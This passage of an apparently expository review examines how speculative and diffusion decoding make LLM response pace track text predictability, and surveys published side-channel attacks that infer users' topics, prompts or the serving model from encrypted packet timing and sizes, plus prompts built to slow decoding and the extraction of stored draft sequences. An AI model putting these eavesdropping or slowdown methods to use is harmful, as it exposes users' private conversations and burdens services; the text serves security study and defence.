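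Other systems draft without a neural network. Some retrieve likely continuations from a collection of texts. Others search the conversation for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and copy what followed. Leviathan and colleagues expected copying to work well when a user asks for changes to an existing story or program, since much of the answer repeats the prompt. They also tried a simple table that predicts each token from the one before it. The server kept only about 20% of the table's guesses for English-to-German translation, but decoding was still 1.25 times as fast.

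When the draft is made by copying, a burst of speed is evidence that the answer is repeating something, but it is little evidence of the model's certainty in general. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024), a survey, compared several methods using the 33-billion-parameter model Vicuna. Copying made one task 1.98 times as fast and another only 1.06 times. The figures for the same tasks were 1.80 and 1.31 with a small draft model, and 2.53 and 2.14 with EAGLE. The first task sped up more with all three methods, but the gap between the two tasks varied a great deal.

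Cheng and colleagues give an example of how the design of the draft program affects the pace. Suppose a reply could begin with either "of course" or "no problem". A parallel draft program, which predicts all positions at once, may combine the two into "of problem". The large model then rejects "problem", although it was almost certain to follow "of" with "course". Their method, DSpark, avoids many such errors with a small component that adjusts each guess to the one before it.

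Zhou and colleagues measured this effect with sampled guesses by comparing acceptance rates after the large model's most likely token and after a less likely one. The rate was about 40 percentage points lower after the less likely token with parallel draft programs, but only 8 or 9 points lower with programs that link each guess to the previous one. Two services running the same large model with different draft programs could therefore write the same sentence at different paces.

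### Which texts are fast?

In *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report ordinary speeds for three kinds of text, using a large and a small model from the Qwen2.5 series. The server kept an average of 6.0 tokens per round for mathematics problems, 5.9 for short programs and 2.5 for news summaries. It produced a token about every 12 ms for mathematics and code and every 27 ms for summaries. The researchers attribute the gap to the many acceptable ways of phrasing a summary, which give the two models' predictions more opportunities to differ.

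Zhou and colleagues tested the link with uncertainty directly. They measured the entropy of the large model's distribution at each position, which is

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is about 0.9 for probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and about 6.9 for 1,000 equally likely tokens. Across ten sets of tasks, tokens per round tended to fall as average entropy rose, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.86 for three types of draft program. On the five sets with the lowest entropy, parallel draft programs averaged 5.7 tokens per round, compared with 3.3 on the other five.

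These tests used draft programs that always propose their most probable token, so a link between pace and certainty is partly built into the rule. But the link also appeared when the draft sampled its guesses, with DSpark averaging 7.1 tokens per round on the low-entropy tasks and 4.2 on the others. Overlap between the draft's and the large model's distributions is distinct from certainty, but a small predictor seems to match a large model's distribution less closely when many continuations are plausible.

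The subject of a text predicts its entropy poorly. The lowest average entropy in the study, 0.07, came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The highest, 0.53, came from SWE-Bench, in which a model has to fix problems in real software projects. An observer who took a fast pace as a sign of programming would therefore recognise LiveCodeBench but miss SWE-Bench.

Abdellatif's results suggest the opposite. The draft model was TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and the large model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion. Of four types of text, chat had the highest entropy, 1.25, and the highest acceptance rate, 56.5%. Mathematics had a slightly lower entropy, 1.15, and the lowest acceptance rate, 51.8%. Abdellatif suggests that both models had learned the same stock phrases for conversation, while the small model was bad at predicting the right numbers and symbols.

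Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, describe much higher acceptance for code than for open-ended chat. Abdellatif used old, small models and only 50 prompts per category, and stopped each answer at 64 tokens, so stock opening phrases made up much of the chat text. The draft model was also an ordinary small one, not trained to imitate the larger model. Abdellatif's result is still a useful counterexample because it shows that the ranking of text types can change with the pair of models.

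The link is also much weaker for individual tokens than for averages over whole tasks. Abdellatif found rank correlations of only −0.15 to −0.20 between entropy and acceptance. *EntMTP* (2026) describes an attempt to predict whether the next round would yield just one token, using data that included entropy and recent acceptance. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored between 0.55 and 0.70. Entropy was the best single predictor of the next round's length for mathematics, code and science questions, but recent acceptance was better for chat and literary text. The average pace of a long answer may therefore indicate how predictable the text is, but one slow round is weak evidence of how certain the model was of a particular word.

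### Changing the text alone

Comparisons between tasks do not show whether the text itself causes the difference in pace. Two studies of prompts designed to lower acceptance provide more direct evidence, because they kept the models and software the same and changed only the text. Both aimed to make a service slower and more expensive. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this aim from inferring information from a service's timing.

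In *Speedbumps*, Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) tested seven drafting methods, including separate models, extra heads and retrieval. The prompts removed roughly an eighth to a third of the speed-up, depending on the task. In the worst case, the large model needed about three times as many forward passes per token. Wang and colleagues increased the average time for a mathematics answer by about 60%, while accuracy fell by only two percentage points.

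Part of the slowdown may come from changes in the answers. Jones and colleagues found that their prompts made answers worse, and that most of the slowdown disappeared when they required the quality to stay the same. Either way, the pace depended on the content. But these prompts are extreme, and they don't show how much the pace differs between two ordinary questions.

### Who uses it in 2026?

Speculative decoding is now common in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Zhou and colleagues list several recent models that come with a draft program or support one:

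- Qwen3.8 and a preview of Tencent's Hy4 use multi-token prediction.
- A fast mode of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro uses DFlash, a parallel draft program.
- Nvidia supplies both DFlash and DSpark for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.
- DeepSeek supplies DSpark for V4-Pro.

The main serving engines also support the method. *SPEED-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that measures acceptance for different kinds of text, runs on vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. But operators can leave speculative decoding off, so software support does not show how many services use it.

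DeepSeek provides the clearest evidence from a live service. Cheng and colleagues report that it used DSpark to serve DeepSeek-V4 to real users. Each user of the smaller version, V4-Flash, received text 60 to 85% faster than with the company's earlier multi-token prediction, at the same total output. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model that uses the same method and drafts five tokens at a time. None of the models listed above are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which disclose less about how they run their services.

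Streaming can make these rounds visible to outside observers. In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe bursts of packets separated by short silences. Other researchers have recognised prompts from this pattern.

DSpark makes the pattern harder to interpret because the number of guesses it checks changes constantly. A small component estimates how likely each guess is to be accepted, and a scheduler weighs these estimates against the server's load. Checking a doubtful guess has almost no downside on a quiet server, but on a busy one it takes up capacity that another user's request could have used, so the scheduler drops the guess.

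A busy server that checks only one guess per round averages 1.9 tokens per round on a text with an acceptance rate of 0.9. A quiet server that checks four guesses averages about the same on a text with a rate of 0.5. An observer who knew only the average pace could not tell a predictable text on a busy server from a less predictable one on a quiet server. Burst sizes would help, since the busy server could never send more than two tokens at once.

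Heavy load also reduces the benefit of speculative decoding. In tests by Zhou and colleagues with Qwen3-8B, their best draft program made decoding 2.67 times as fast for a single request, but only 1.49 times as fast with 64 requests at once. When the model checked 16 tokens at a time instead of 8, most of the remaining gain disappeared.

### Diffusion models and "bits to rounds"

Diffusion language models can also produce several tokens in one pass, but without a separate draft. In each pass, the model predicts a token for every position that is still blank, and the program keeps some of the predictions. Most systems divide a long answer into blocks and complete them from left to right.

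The program has to decide which predictions to accept in each round. If it always filled in the same number of positions, the number of rounds would depend only on the length of the text. Many programs instead fill in every position where the model's confidence, the probability of the most likely token, passes a threshold. A predictable text then needs fewer rounds than an unpredictable one of the same length. If no position passes, the program fills in the one with the highest confidence so that it does not get stuck.

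Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Bits to Rounds*, prove a relation between the number of rounds and the information in the text. The information in a text **x** is −ln *p*(**x**), which is large when the model considers the text improbable. Their proof covers a common rule under which a round may fill in *k* positions only if each has a confidence *c* that satisfies

$$(k+1)(1-c)\le f,$$

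where *f* is a number up to 1 that the operator chooses. With *f* = 0.5, a round that fills in four positions needs a confidence of at least 0.9 for each. A token with probability 0.9 carries −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 units of information, so the four together carry at most 0.42. Nine positions need a confidence of 0.95 each and carry at most 0.46. However many positions the program fills in, the total for a round never exceeds *f*.

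Since the rounds together must supply all the information in the text, the number of rounds *R* satisfies

$$R\ge\frac{-\ln p(\mathbf{x})-\epsilon}{f}.$$

The term *ε* allows for the error from predicting several positions separately when the choice at one might affect another. If this error is negligible and *f* is 0.5, a text with 20 units of information needs at least 40 rounds. Fu and colleagues also prove a weaker bound without this term, which gives at least 29 rounds for the same text if it is 512 tokens long.

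By the first bound, a text that took *R* rounds carries at most *fR* + *ε* units of information, so an observer who counted the rounds could infer that a quick answer must have been fairly predictable. A slow answer may also have been predictable, because the bound sets only a minimum number of rounds. Unlike the pace of speculative decoding, the pace here depends on the confidence of a single model, so disagreement with a draft can't slow it down.

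Fu and colleagues tested the relation with the open model LLaDA-8B on 200 mathematics questions, at five settings of *f*. The number of rounds rose almost linearly with the information in the text. But they left out the rounds in which no position passed the threshold, because the proof does not cover them. At the strictest setting, these made up 23.5% of the rounds and supplied about two thirds of the information. An observer's timing of the whole answer would include both kinds of round, so the total would follow the information less closely than this result suggests.

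The number of rounds also depends on the order in which the program fills in positions. Suppose a short piece of code uses the same variable name in three places, and "ans", "result" and "res" are all reasonable choices. The model has low confidence in all three places, so a cautious program leaves them until last. Once it fills in one of them, the other two become almost certain. Fu and colleagues developed a method that fills in some of these uncertain but informative positions early. It needed 26 to 61% fewer rounds than the usual threshold method at similar accuracy, so an observer would have to know which method a service uses before drawing conclusions from the number of rounds.

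Commercial diffusion models existed in 2025, and Fu and colleagues name Mercury, Seed Diffusion and Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion. The bound would apply to such a service only if the service used this kind of confidence threshold. If it filled in a fixed number of positions per round, an observer could infer the length of the answer from the number of rounds, but nothing about the model's confidence.

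## What have eavesdroppers learned from response timing alone?

Differences in pace help a network observer only if they persist as the response travels from the server to the user. Carlini and Nasr of Google DeepMind published the first attacks that exploit these differences in October 2024, after warning OpenAI in January and Anthropic in April. The commercial models they tested are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use the same basic method.

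### A test between two hypotheses

In the simplest version of Carlini and Nasr's guessing game, a user sends one of two prompts, and the observer must guess which one. The observer first sends each prompt to the same service many times and records the gaps between packets. Carlini and Nasr used about 100 recordings on open systems and 250 per prompt on commercial ones.

The observer then fits a statistical model to each set of recordings. Carlini and Nasr mostly used Gaussian mixtures, which describe the gaps as a blend of several bell curves. With speculative decoding, one curve might cover the short gaps between tokens from the same round and another the longer waits between rounds.

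When the user sends the real prompt, the observer records the gaps $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and compares how well the two models fit them:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid A)}{\Pr(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid B)}.$$

If both prompts were equally likely beforehand, the best guess is A when the ratio is above 1 and B when it is below. An observer who wants fewer false alarms can require a higher ratio before naming A, but will miss more cases of A.

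Small timing differences add up quickly. Suppose 60% of the gaps are short under prompt A and 40% under prompt B. Each short gap multiplies the likelihood ratio of A to B by 1.5, and each long gap divides it by 1.5. If an answer has 60 short gaps and 40 long ones, the ratio is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to one in favour of A. Real gaps are not independent, so they provide less evidence than this.

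The answer's length could also reveal the prompt, so Carlini and Nasr requested only 150 tokens per answer to rule this out. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) also define the leak by whether an observer can tell messages apart, but their attack combines packet timing with packet sizes.

### Conversations on open systems

Carlini and Nasr ran open models on FastChat, a program for serving language models, with an encrypted connection and five speed-up methods. They first tested two prompts, one asking for the first 50 numbers in order and the other for 50 random numbers. An observer could tell the prompts apart almost every time with all five methods.

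Counting and random numbers are an especially easy pair to tell apart, because a draft program can nearly always guess which number follows 17 in a count but can rarely guess the next random number.

A second test was closer to ordinary use. A simulated user asked for either medical advice or programming help, and ChatGPT wrote the user's replies for up to eight more rounds. After training on separate conversations, the observer identified the topic correctly 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the speed-up method, compared with 50% for guessing. The observer was considerably less accurate after one answer than after the full conversation. Carlini and Nasr warn against using these figures to rank the methods, because some methods required different underlying models.

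### Easy and hard prompts on GPT-4

OpenAI did not disclose how it sped up its models, so Carlini and Nasr first checked whether the speed depended on the task. They timed the first 100 tokens of answers to easy prompts, such as counting from 1 to 100, and to harder ones, such as writing a program that checks whether a number is prime.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on easy and hard prompts. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo from January 2024 was about 10% faster on the easy prompts, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on them. Speculative decoding would produce this pattern, but so would several other methods. The attack also became more successful with each release. Within the GPT and Claude families, larger models were easier to attack than smaller ones.

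GPT-3.5 was the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models tested, but the observer still distinguished the two prompts about numbers with 94.7% accuracy over 500 new answers. With a stricter threshold, the observer could identify half of the cases without false alarms.

The gaps between tokens were similar for both prompts over the first 50 tokens. After that, answers that listed the numbers in order began to alternate between a delay and two very fast tokens, while answers with random numbers continued as before. Carlini and Nasr suspect that the service switched to a different way of generating text partway through the answer. If so, the observer was partly detecting how OpenAI had configured its software, and the same model on another server might not show the pattern.

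### Where timing was not enough

On Claude 3 Opus, timing alone gave a success rate of only 60%. Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so the gaps between packets could differ between two runs of the same prompt even if the model generated the tokens at the same pace.

Each token added about 150 bytes to a packet, so Carlini and Nasr could count the tokens in a packet from its size. They used the counts to line up the timings, and the success rate rose to 100%. In *NETECHO*, Zhang and colleagues do the reverse, using steady intervals between packets to work out which packets belong to the same generation step.

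Carlini and Nasr also attacked the ChatGPT website, but they used packet sizes as well as timing, so their results do not show how much an observer could have learned from timing alone. After Gaussian mixtures had success rates below 30%, they trained a small neural network on the first 400 packets of each answer. From one answer, the network distinguished medical from programming questions with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. It also identified the language of a story, out of ten possible languages, with 49% accuracy for GPT-4 and 48% for GPT-4o, compared with 10% by chance.

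Carlini and Nasr also considered an active attacker who can add text to a user's prompts and trigger repeated requests, but sees only the timing of the answers. On open systems, this attacker could identify which of 1,000 known prompts the user had chosen, and could find questions whose timing revealed a digit of a secret number at least 97% of the time.

### How long a signature lasts

A timing signature is useful only while the service keeps running the same way. Carlini and Nasr trained their attack on one day and repeated it over the following month without retraining.

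For Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, the success rate stayed high throughout. For GPT-4 Turbo it declined gradually, perhaps because OpenAI kept adjusting its servers or the number of users changed. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it stayed high for weeks and then suddenly fell to chance, which suggests OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

An observer can retrain after such a change but must first notice it. The observer cannot tell from the victim's encrypted traffic whether the guesses are still correct, and so would need to keep sending test prompts to the service.

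### Recognising the model

Timing can also reveal which model wrote an answer. Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) propose in *LLMs Have Rhythm* that customers use this to check what they are paying for. For example, a company might claim to have its own advanced model while secretly forwarding every request to another provider.

The researchers first ran the same prompts through 16 open models on the same GPU. The models came from five families and had 1 to 9 billion parameters. The average gap between tokens ranged from 2.9 ms to 9.9 ms, and larger models were generally slower. Each model's gaps varied so little that most models had a distinct distribution. On a CPU, the averages rose to between 20 and 140 ms, so a timing pattern identifies a combination of model and hardware.

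The network then blurred these differences. The table gives the average gap and its standard deviation, in milliseconds, for three of the models. On the two networks, the gaps are between packets, which can contain more than one token.

| Model | Same machine | Local network | Internet, Qatar to Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 5.7 | 57 ± 101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.4 ± 0.5 | 4.7 ± 6.1 | 81 ± 126 |
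| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 ± 0.7 | 10.3 ± 6.9 | 176 ± 306 |

Irregular delays alone would hardly change the average gap, because a late packet lengthens one gap and shortens the next. The connection therefore probably combined 13 to 20 tokens in a typical packet. The smaller Llama model still had a shorter average gap than the larger one, but the standard deviations were several times the difference between the averages. If the gaps varied independently, an observer comparing averages would need about 240 gaps, or 14 to 20 seconds of continuous text, to distinguish the two models with 95% accuracy.

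A neural network trained on raw packet times and sizes memorised its training data and failed on new data. Alhazbi and colleagues had more success after they calculated 36 statistics for each half-second of traffic, such as how regular the gaps between packets were and how those gaps related to packet sizes. Over the internet, the network's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was then above 0.85 for most of the small models.

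They used the same method on ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, with about 50 minutes of training traffic from each. The average F1 score was 85% on traffic recorded on a different day. It fell to 74% when they trained on traffic recorded in Qatar and tested in Sweden, and to 71% when the traffic passed through a virtual private network (VPN) with a server in Germany. The classifier most often confused models from the same company.

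All the internet results use packet sizes as well as timing. Only the single-machine measurements isolate the gaps between tokens. They show that the distributions of these gaps differ between models, but they don't measure how often an observer would identify the right model.

Pouryousef and colleagues later tested a classifier that used 28 timing statistics and no packet sizes. On new prompts, it picked the correct model out of ten 66.5% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

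They also estimated that the gaps in the response supplied about 1.68 of the $\log_2 10$, or 3.32, bits needed to identify one of ten equally likely models. That is roughly equivalent to narrowing ten candidates down to three. But these packets had not yet crossed the internet, which would have disturbed their timing.

### Topics on newer models

*Whisper Leak* provides the broadest timing-only results for commercial models available in 2025. Two researchers at Microsoft tried to detect whether a user was asking if money laundering is legal. They wrote 100 versions of this question, sent each one 100 times, and mixed the answers with those to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They tested their classifiers on versions of the question that were not used in training.

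They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's precision as its threshold is varied to catch more or fewer of the target conversations. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and the paper gives 50% as the score for guessing. The table shows the best timing-only result among three types of classifier.

| Model | Company running it | Timing-only score |
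|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Microsoft | 85.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | OpenAI | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 83.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Grok 3 mini beta | xAI | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Microsoft | 61.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Amazon | 57.6% |

Timing therefore revealed some information on most services, but much less on some than on others. The same model could also score differently at two companies, which again suggests the serving software matters. Packet sizes gave much better results than timing for most models. The researchers collected all the data before several providers changed their services in response to the findings.

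These scores probably reflect answer length as well as timing. The classifiers received the whole series of gaps, padded with zeros for short answers, which revealed the number of packets in each answer. Carlini and Nasr had removed this effect by requesting a fixed number of tokens. The target conversations also all asked the same question in different wordings, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise a typical answer to it and might have missed other conversations about money laundering.

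*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) repeated Carlini and Nasr's method directly, with far less success. The researchers ran Llama 3 8B with EAGLE speculative decoding on a server more than 1,500 miles from the user. They changed the software to send each token in its own packet, as ChatGPT had done in the original attack. After training on 30 recordings of each of 50 questions about diseases, the observer had to identify which one the user had asked.

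Gaussian mixtures achieved close to the 2% accuracy expected by chance. A random forest classifier reached 14.4% when the language model's temperature was 0.3, but only 4.8% when it was 1. At higher temperatures, a recording of one answer predicts the next one less well. When the researchers simulated a heavily loaded server, the best accuracy fell to 6.4%.

This result differs from the 94.7% for GPT-3.5 because fifty questions about diseases produce similar kinds of text, while a list of consecutive numbers is much more predictable than a list of random numbers. No published study seems to have measured timing alone on commercial models released in 2026.

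### How the tests favour the observer

In most of these experiments, the observer chose from a short list that always contained the right answer. A classifier trained only on medical and programming conversations has to assign a question about cooking to one of those two topics.

The task also gets harder as the number of candidate models grows. When Pouryousef and colleagues used a simple set of 35 timing and size statistics, accuracy fell from 76.0% with five candidates to 48.8% with twenty. Accuracy fell less with their full set of 168 statistics, from 98.5% to 92.2%, but that set included detailed information about packet sizes.

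The observer also usually trained on the same service and settings used in the test. With their full set of statistics, Pouryousef and colleagues identified the model 93.2% of the time under matching conditions. Accuracy fell to between 75.0% and 88.8% when they changed the temperature after training, and to 69.5% when they added instructions around the prompts. An observer rarely knows what hidden instructions an application adds to a user's question.

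### One conversation in a thousand

Like the earlier classification tests, most of these experiments used similar numbers of each kind of conversation, so they understate the false alarms for a rare topic. Suppose a test is 95% accurate, meaning that it flags 95% of the target conversations and correctly ignores 95% of the others. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns the target topic, then 100,000 conversations give these results:

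| | Flagged | Ignored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target topic | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other topics | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged conversations concern the target topic. About 1.9% of flags are therefore correct, even though the test classifies 95% of all conversations correctly.

An observer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. For GPT-3.5, the observer caught half of the cases without any false alarms. But if about 250 of the 500 test answers were to the other prompt, a false alarm rate as high as 1.2% could still plausibly have produced none. At that rate, 100,000 conversations would give about 1,200 false alarms and 50 correct alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.05%, and a test would need many thousands of unrelated conversations to confirm this.

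*Whisper Leak* projects results for an even rarer topic, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target. GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's servers had the highest timing-only score. Even the researchers' best classifier for that model, which could also use packet sizes, would be right in only about one of every 90 alarms at a threshold that caught 5% of the targets.

Observing several conversations from the same user can make up for a low base rate. In the example with a 95% accurate test, each alarm multiplies the odds of the target topic by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Suppose one user in 1,000 always asks about the topic and the others never do. One alarm raises the probability that a particular user asks about the topic from 0.1% to 1.9%. Alarms on that user's first two conversations raise it to 27%, and alarms on the first three raise it to 87%.

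This calculation assumes that the test's mistakes are independent. If a user often asks about a harmless subject with similar timing, the test could raise the same false alarm every time, making the observer more confident but no more likely to be right.

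## How much more do packet sizes reveal than timing?

A network observer who records when packets arrive can also record how large they are. On one test server, an observer could correctly identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked 77.6% of the time using packet sizes, compared with 14.4% using arrival times. But the gap varies considerably between studies, and in a few cases timing revealed more.

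### Why encryption leaves sizes visible

AI services usually encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard that protects most websites. *Whisper Leak* explains that modern TLS ciphers combine the message with a secret stream of the same length, so the encrypted version is longer only by a constant:

$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C.$$

Revealing message length is not a flaw in TLS. Cryptographers often judge a cipher by a game in which an observer picks two messages, someone encrypts one of them at random, and the observer guesses which one was encrypted. The messages are indistinguishable if no practical observer can guess noticeably better than chance. The usual rules require the two messages to be the same length, because a cipher could hide length only by padding short messages to match long ones.

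Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) apply indistinguishability to language model services, where the observer sees the sizes and times of an answer's packets. If the observer guesses correctly with probability *P*, cryptographers call 2*P* − 1 the observer's advantage. It is 0 for an observer who guesses at random and 1 for one who is always right.

The standard form of this test is strict because it must hold for every pair of messages. Carlini and Nasr could tell a list of consecutive numbers from a list of random ones on GPT-3.5 with 94.7% accuracy, an advantage of 0.89. That pair alone would be enough for GPT-3.5 to fail the test, even if most other pairs looked alike.

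Soleimani and colleagues also showed that real services fail it. Their attack works out the size of each token and whether the server used an optimisation such as speculative decoding to produce it. It predicted private details in medical and financial applications with 71 to 92% accuracy on a vLLM server and 50 to 90% on ChatGPT. An accuracy of 50% could be no better than guessing if a detail had only two equally likely values.

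### Characters and tokens

A packet's size can reveal how many characters it contains and how many tokens.

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used packet sizes to work out the number of characters in each token. If each packet carries one token, the observer subtracts the fixed overhead to get the token's length. Some services instead sent the whole answer so far in every message, so the observer takes the difference in size between one message and the next. An answer beginning "I have an itchy rash" would give the lengths 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5, counting each space as part of the word after it.

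Many sentences fit the same lengths. If the blanks in "She has a ___ and a ___" are nouns of four and five letters, there are nearly 800,000 possibilities. The researchers trained a language model to turn lengths into text, with sample answers to teach it the assistant's style. For each new sentence, the model used its reconstruction of the previous one as context. It accurately reconstructed 27% of the answers and identified the topic of 53%.

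A token's length does not depend on how the server chose it. The word "rash" has four letters whether the model gave it a high or low probability. This attack therefore reveals the text but nothing further about the decoding procedure.

In speculative decoding, a server may send all the tokens from one round together. A larger packet then means that the large model accepted more guesses, which an observer can learn without measuring timing.

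In *NETECHO*, Zhang and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek's API, where each token comes with about 264 bytes of data besides its characters. A packet of 804 bytes must contain three tokens, because three times 264 is 792. The remaining 12 bytes are the tokens' characters.

DeepSeek's website sent each token in its own packet. An observer could read each token's length from the packet size but needed timing to count the tokens per forward pass, since three packets in quick succession came from the same pass. An attack based on packet sizes may therefore still need timing information.

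Zhang and colleagues then compared packet sizes with timing in six set-ups. Their classifier had to choose among ten topics in a set of medical or legal conversations, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Set-up | Token counts only: medical / legal | With character lengths: medical / legal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek website | 73.3% / 54.5% | 98.2% / 92.9% |
| DeepSeek API | 72.6% / 53.8% | 93.7% / 88.7% |
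| GPT-4o API | 11.0% / 10.1% | 73.0% / 80.7% |
| Website built on the GPT-4o API | 11.2% / 10.5% | 92.0% / 89.2% |
| vLLM website, up to 6 guesses | 77.7% / 64.9% | 91.6% / 89.6% |
| vLLM API, up to 3 guesses | 76.5% / 60.9% | 87.4% / 85.6% |

Token counts revealed almost nothing about GPT-4o because 98% of its packets contained exactly two tokens. Character lengths were informative in every case, and more so when the observer could see the length of each token, as on the website built on GPT-4o, than when only the total for a pair was visible.

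### Recognising a question from its token counts

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* examines token counts in more detail, using a medical chatbot that answers a limited set of questions, such as what causes shingles or who is most at risk of diabetes. The trace is the number of tokens produced in each round. Packet size stands in for this number, and the two had a correlation of 0.75 in one test.

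The observer first asks each of 50 questions up to 30 times and trains a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. In the test, the classifier must identify the question behind each of 250 new traces, five per question.

The researchers tested four systems that get their guesses from different places. REST copies them from a store of 120,000 past conversations. LADE reuses short sequences that the model generated earlier. BiLD uses a small draft model, and EAGLE uses a small predictor attached to the large model. The table gives the paper's main accuracies. Chance accuracy is 2%.

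| System | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24.0% |

The higher temperature lowered accuracy for every system except REST, whose accuracy hardly fell. The researchers attribute REST's distinctive traces to copying, which gives it higher and steadier acceptance. But the table does not isolate the effect of the drafting method, because the systems ran different large models and only EAGLE was tested over a long-distance connection.

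The packet sizes in these tests reflected the number of characters as well as the number of tokens. The researchers padded every token to the same length so that packet size depended only on the number of tokens. At a temperature of 0.3, accuracy was still about 80% for BiLD and 40 to 50% for LADE. At 1.0, it was about 30% for BiLD and 20% for LADE.

### Does the trace identify the disease or the answer?

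A classifier might rely only on structural differences between answers about causes and answers about symptoms, so the researchers wrote a second set of 50 questions, all asking for the symptoms of a disease. At a temperature of 0.8, accuracy was 70.8% for LADE and 77.6% for BiLD, no lower than for the mixed questions. The traces evidently differed even between answers with the same structure.

Rewording the questions reduced accuracy much more. The researchers trained the classifier on the original questions and tested it on versions that ChatGPT had rephrased, such as "What is the underlying cause of shingles?" At a temperature of 0.8, accuracy fell from 68% to about 19% for LADE, from 52% to 20% for BiLD, and from nearly 100% to 40% for REST. These accuracies are still well above chance, but the drop suggests that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise particular answers.

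In a harder test, the observer did not know the questions put to the chatbot and trained instead on questions about the symptoms of 50 common diseases. The scoring was more lenient, since a guess counted as correct if the disease it named shared symptoms with the real one. The observer's accuracy was 35 to 36% for REST and 23 to 25% for LADE and BiLD, compared with 6% for picking a disease at random. Both lists of questions included the one about symptoms of the common cold, so they were not entirely separate.

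Customers can also exploit token counts, because they see the text and can tell which tokens arrived together. With REST, those tokens must come from the stored conversations. The researchers extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours by repeatedly asking the model to continue phrases they had already found. They could also learn LADE's settings. When the model is asked to repeat one letter 60 times, nearly every guess is correct, so the largest number of tokens in a round shows the system's limit.

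### Sizes and times on the same server

The EAGLE test allows the most direct comparison between sizes and timing, because the questions, model, server and type of classifier were the same.

| Signal | Temperature 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes | 77.6% | 65.6% | 44.8% | 24.0% |
| Arrival times | 14.4% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Arrival times, simulated heavy load | 6.4% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

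Without the extra load, packet sizes were five to eleven times as accurate as arrival times. Network delays change the gaps between packets but not their sizes.

Several details of the test make the exact ratio uncertain. The researchers modified vLLM to send each token separately, and they simulated heavy load with a statistical model of slower and more variable rounds rather than testing a server full of real users. They report the same accuracy for packet sizes with and without load, on the grounds that load does not affect the sizes.

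That may not be quite true here. The researchers rebuilt the rounds by adding together the sizes of packets that arrived within 55 ms of each other, so a long enough delay could split one group or merge two.

This step also suggests that timing could reveal more than the 14.4% result indicates. An observer could get a rough token count from timing alone by counting the packets in each 55 ms group. The comparison shows that sizes were far more useful than gaps to this classifier, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what timing attacks could reveal.

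### Where timing does as well

*Whisper Leak* ran its money-laundering test on 28 commercial models and compared packet sizes, timing, and both together. The table gives the best score from three types of classifier, and guessing would score 50%. The second column gives the estimated number of tokens in each message from the server.

| Model | Tokens per message | Sizes only | Timing only | Both |
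|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.0% | 67.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 1.0 | 91.0% | 85.4% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.0 | 74.9% | 57.6% | 77.5% |

For most models, packet sizes alone worked nearly as well as sizes and timing together. Timing scored higher than sizes on only four of the 28 models, three of which were Google's. Google's servers put roughly 18 to 56 tokens in each message, which hides the lengths of individual tokens. But Qwen2.5 Plus also grouped its tokens and was still easy to attack, so grouping is not the full explanation.

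Combining packet sizes with timing can help an observer. For Claude 3 Haiku, either signal alone gave about 80%, and the two together gave 91%. But adding timing sometimes lowered the score. For one type of neural network, the median score across the 28 models was about 97% with sizes alone, 71% with timing alone and 95% with both. An ideal observer could ignore unhelpful data, but the timing data probably gave this network more opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

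### One target among ten thousand

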